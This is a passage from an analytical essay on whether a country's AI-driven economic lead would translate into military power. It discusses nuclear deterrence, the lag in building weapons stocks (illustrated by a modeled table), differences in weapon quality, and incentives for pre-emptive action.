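But deterrence doesn't end coercion or even the risk of war, Winter-Levy says in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Nuclear theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis argue that contests between nuclear states depend less on which has the stronger economy than on which will take the greater risk. A government will take enormous risks to survive, but its nuclear threats are less believable in a dispute about tariffs or access to chips. North Korea's weapons may protect it from invasion, but they haven't made it rich or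 given it much say over the rules of world trade. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they would have to depend on an ally's.

Davidson replied that his essay should have dealt with this. He argued that a country with such a large economic lead would also gain a large technological lead, and could probably at some point remove its rivals' ability to strike back. He called this part more speculative. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the summary of the same interview, lists three ways this might happen. AI could help find and destroy all of an enemy's weapons at once, disable the networks that command them, or improve missile defences.

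Winter-Levy and Lalwani, his colleague at Carnegie, doubt that AI will end deterrence. A first strike that destroyed 95% of a rival's weapons could still leave enough to destroy several cities, and the leader ordering it couldn't test the plan beforehand. The two still think AI could make a nuclear world more dangerous by encouraging arms races and shortening the time leaders have to respond.

Another reader of Davidson's essay suggested that a leader could escape deterrence by moving its industry into space, so that a nuclear attack on Earth would do little harm to its economy. The reader imagined this happening 50 years after the initial jump in AI abilities. On the rescaled timetable, a laggard would lose its share of output decades earlier, while nearly all of the leader's people and factories were still within range of a nuclear attack.

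### Turning output into usable force

Even without nuclear weapons, a country's armed forces wouldn't shrink as fast as its share of output, because output is what a country produces in a year, while armies fight with weapons accumulated over many years. Designing new weapons is also slow. The American government awarded the main development contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015.

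During the nineteenth century, the delay between growing output and building weapons hardly mattered. A ship took a few years to build, while the loss of output share took more than a century, so the leaders had plenty of time to turn their growing output into fleets. At AI-era growth gaps, shares of output could shift before countries had time to turn their new output into weapons.

Suppose each side starts with weapons worth ten years of military spending and spends the same fixed fraction of its output on new ones, which last throughout the period. Suppose also that the laggard's output doesn't grow, and that its share of total output falls from 32.9% to 4.5%, as China's did.

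| Growth gap | Time | Laggard's final share of output | Laggard's share of weapons if they arrive at once | Laggard's share of weapons if they take three years to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 12.8 years | 4.5% | 15% | 22% |
| 50 points | 5.8 years | 4.5% | 19% | 30% |
| 100 points | 3.4 years | 4.5% | 22% | 33% |

In the last row, the laggard has lost most of its share of output but still has almost exactly its original third of the world's weapons, because the weapons the leader ordered during the years of fastest growth haven't arrived yet. For a few years, the laggard is economically weak but can still defend itself or bargain from strength.

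The table measures weapons by cost, so it misses differences in quality. If new weapons make old ones useless, the existing stock gives no protection. China's large economy didn't help it in 1840 because its forces had far too few warships and modern guns. A commenter on Davidson's essay argues that if AI made progress 100 times faster, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary military development. The side in the lead might then need to spend only a small fraction of its output to win.

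Automated factories could also shorten the delay, especially for cheap weapons such as drones. A car plant could switch to making drones much sooner than a shipyard could deliver an aircraft carrier. At a 100-point gap, if delivery took three months instead of three years, the laggard's share of weapons would fall to about 23% by the end of the loss.

Both the leading country and the one falling behind could see the change coming. A government that expected its forces to become useless within three years would have a reason to use them, or threaten to, while they were still effective. The leading country would know this and might act first. China's decline was too gradual to create such a deadline. Governments facing one would also have much less time to negotiate.
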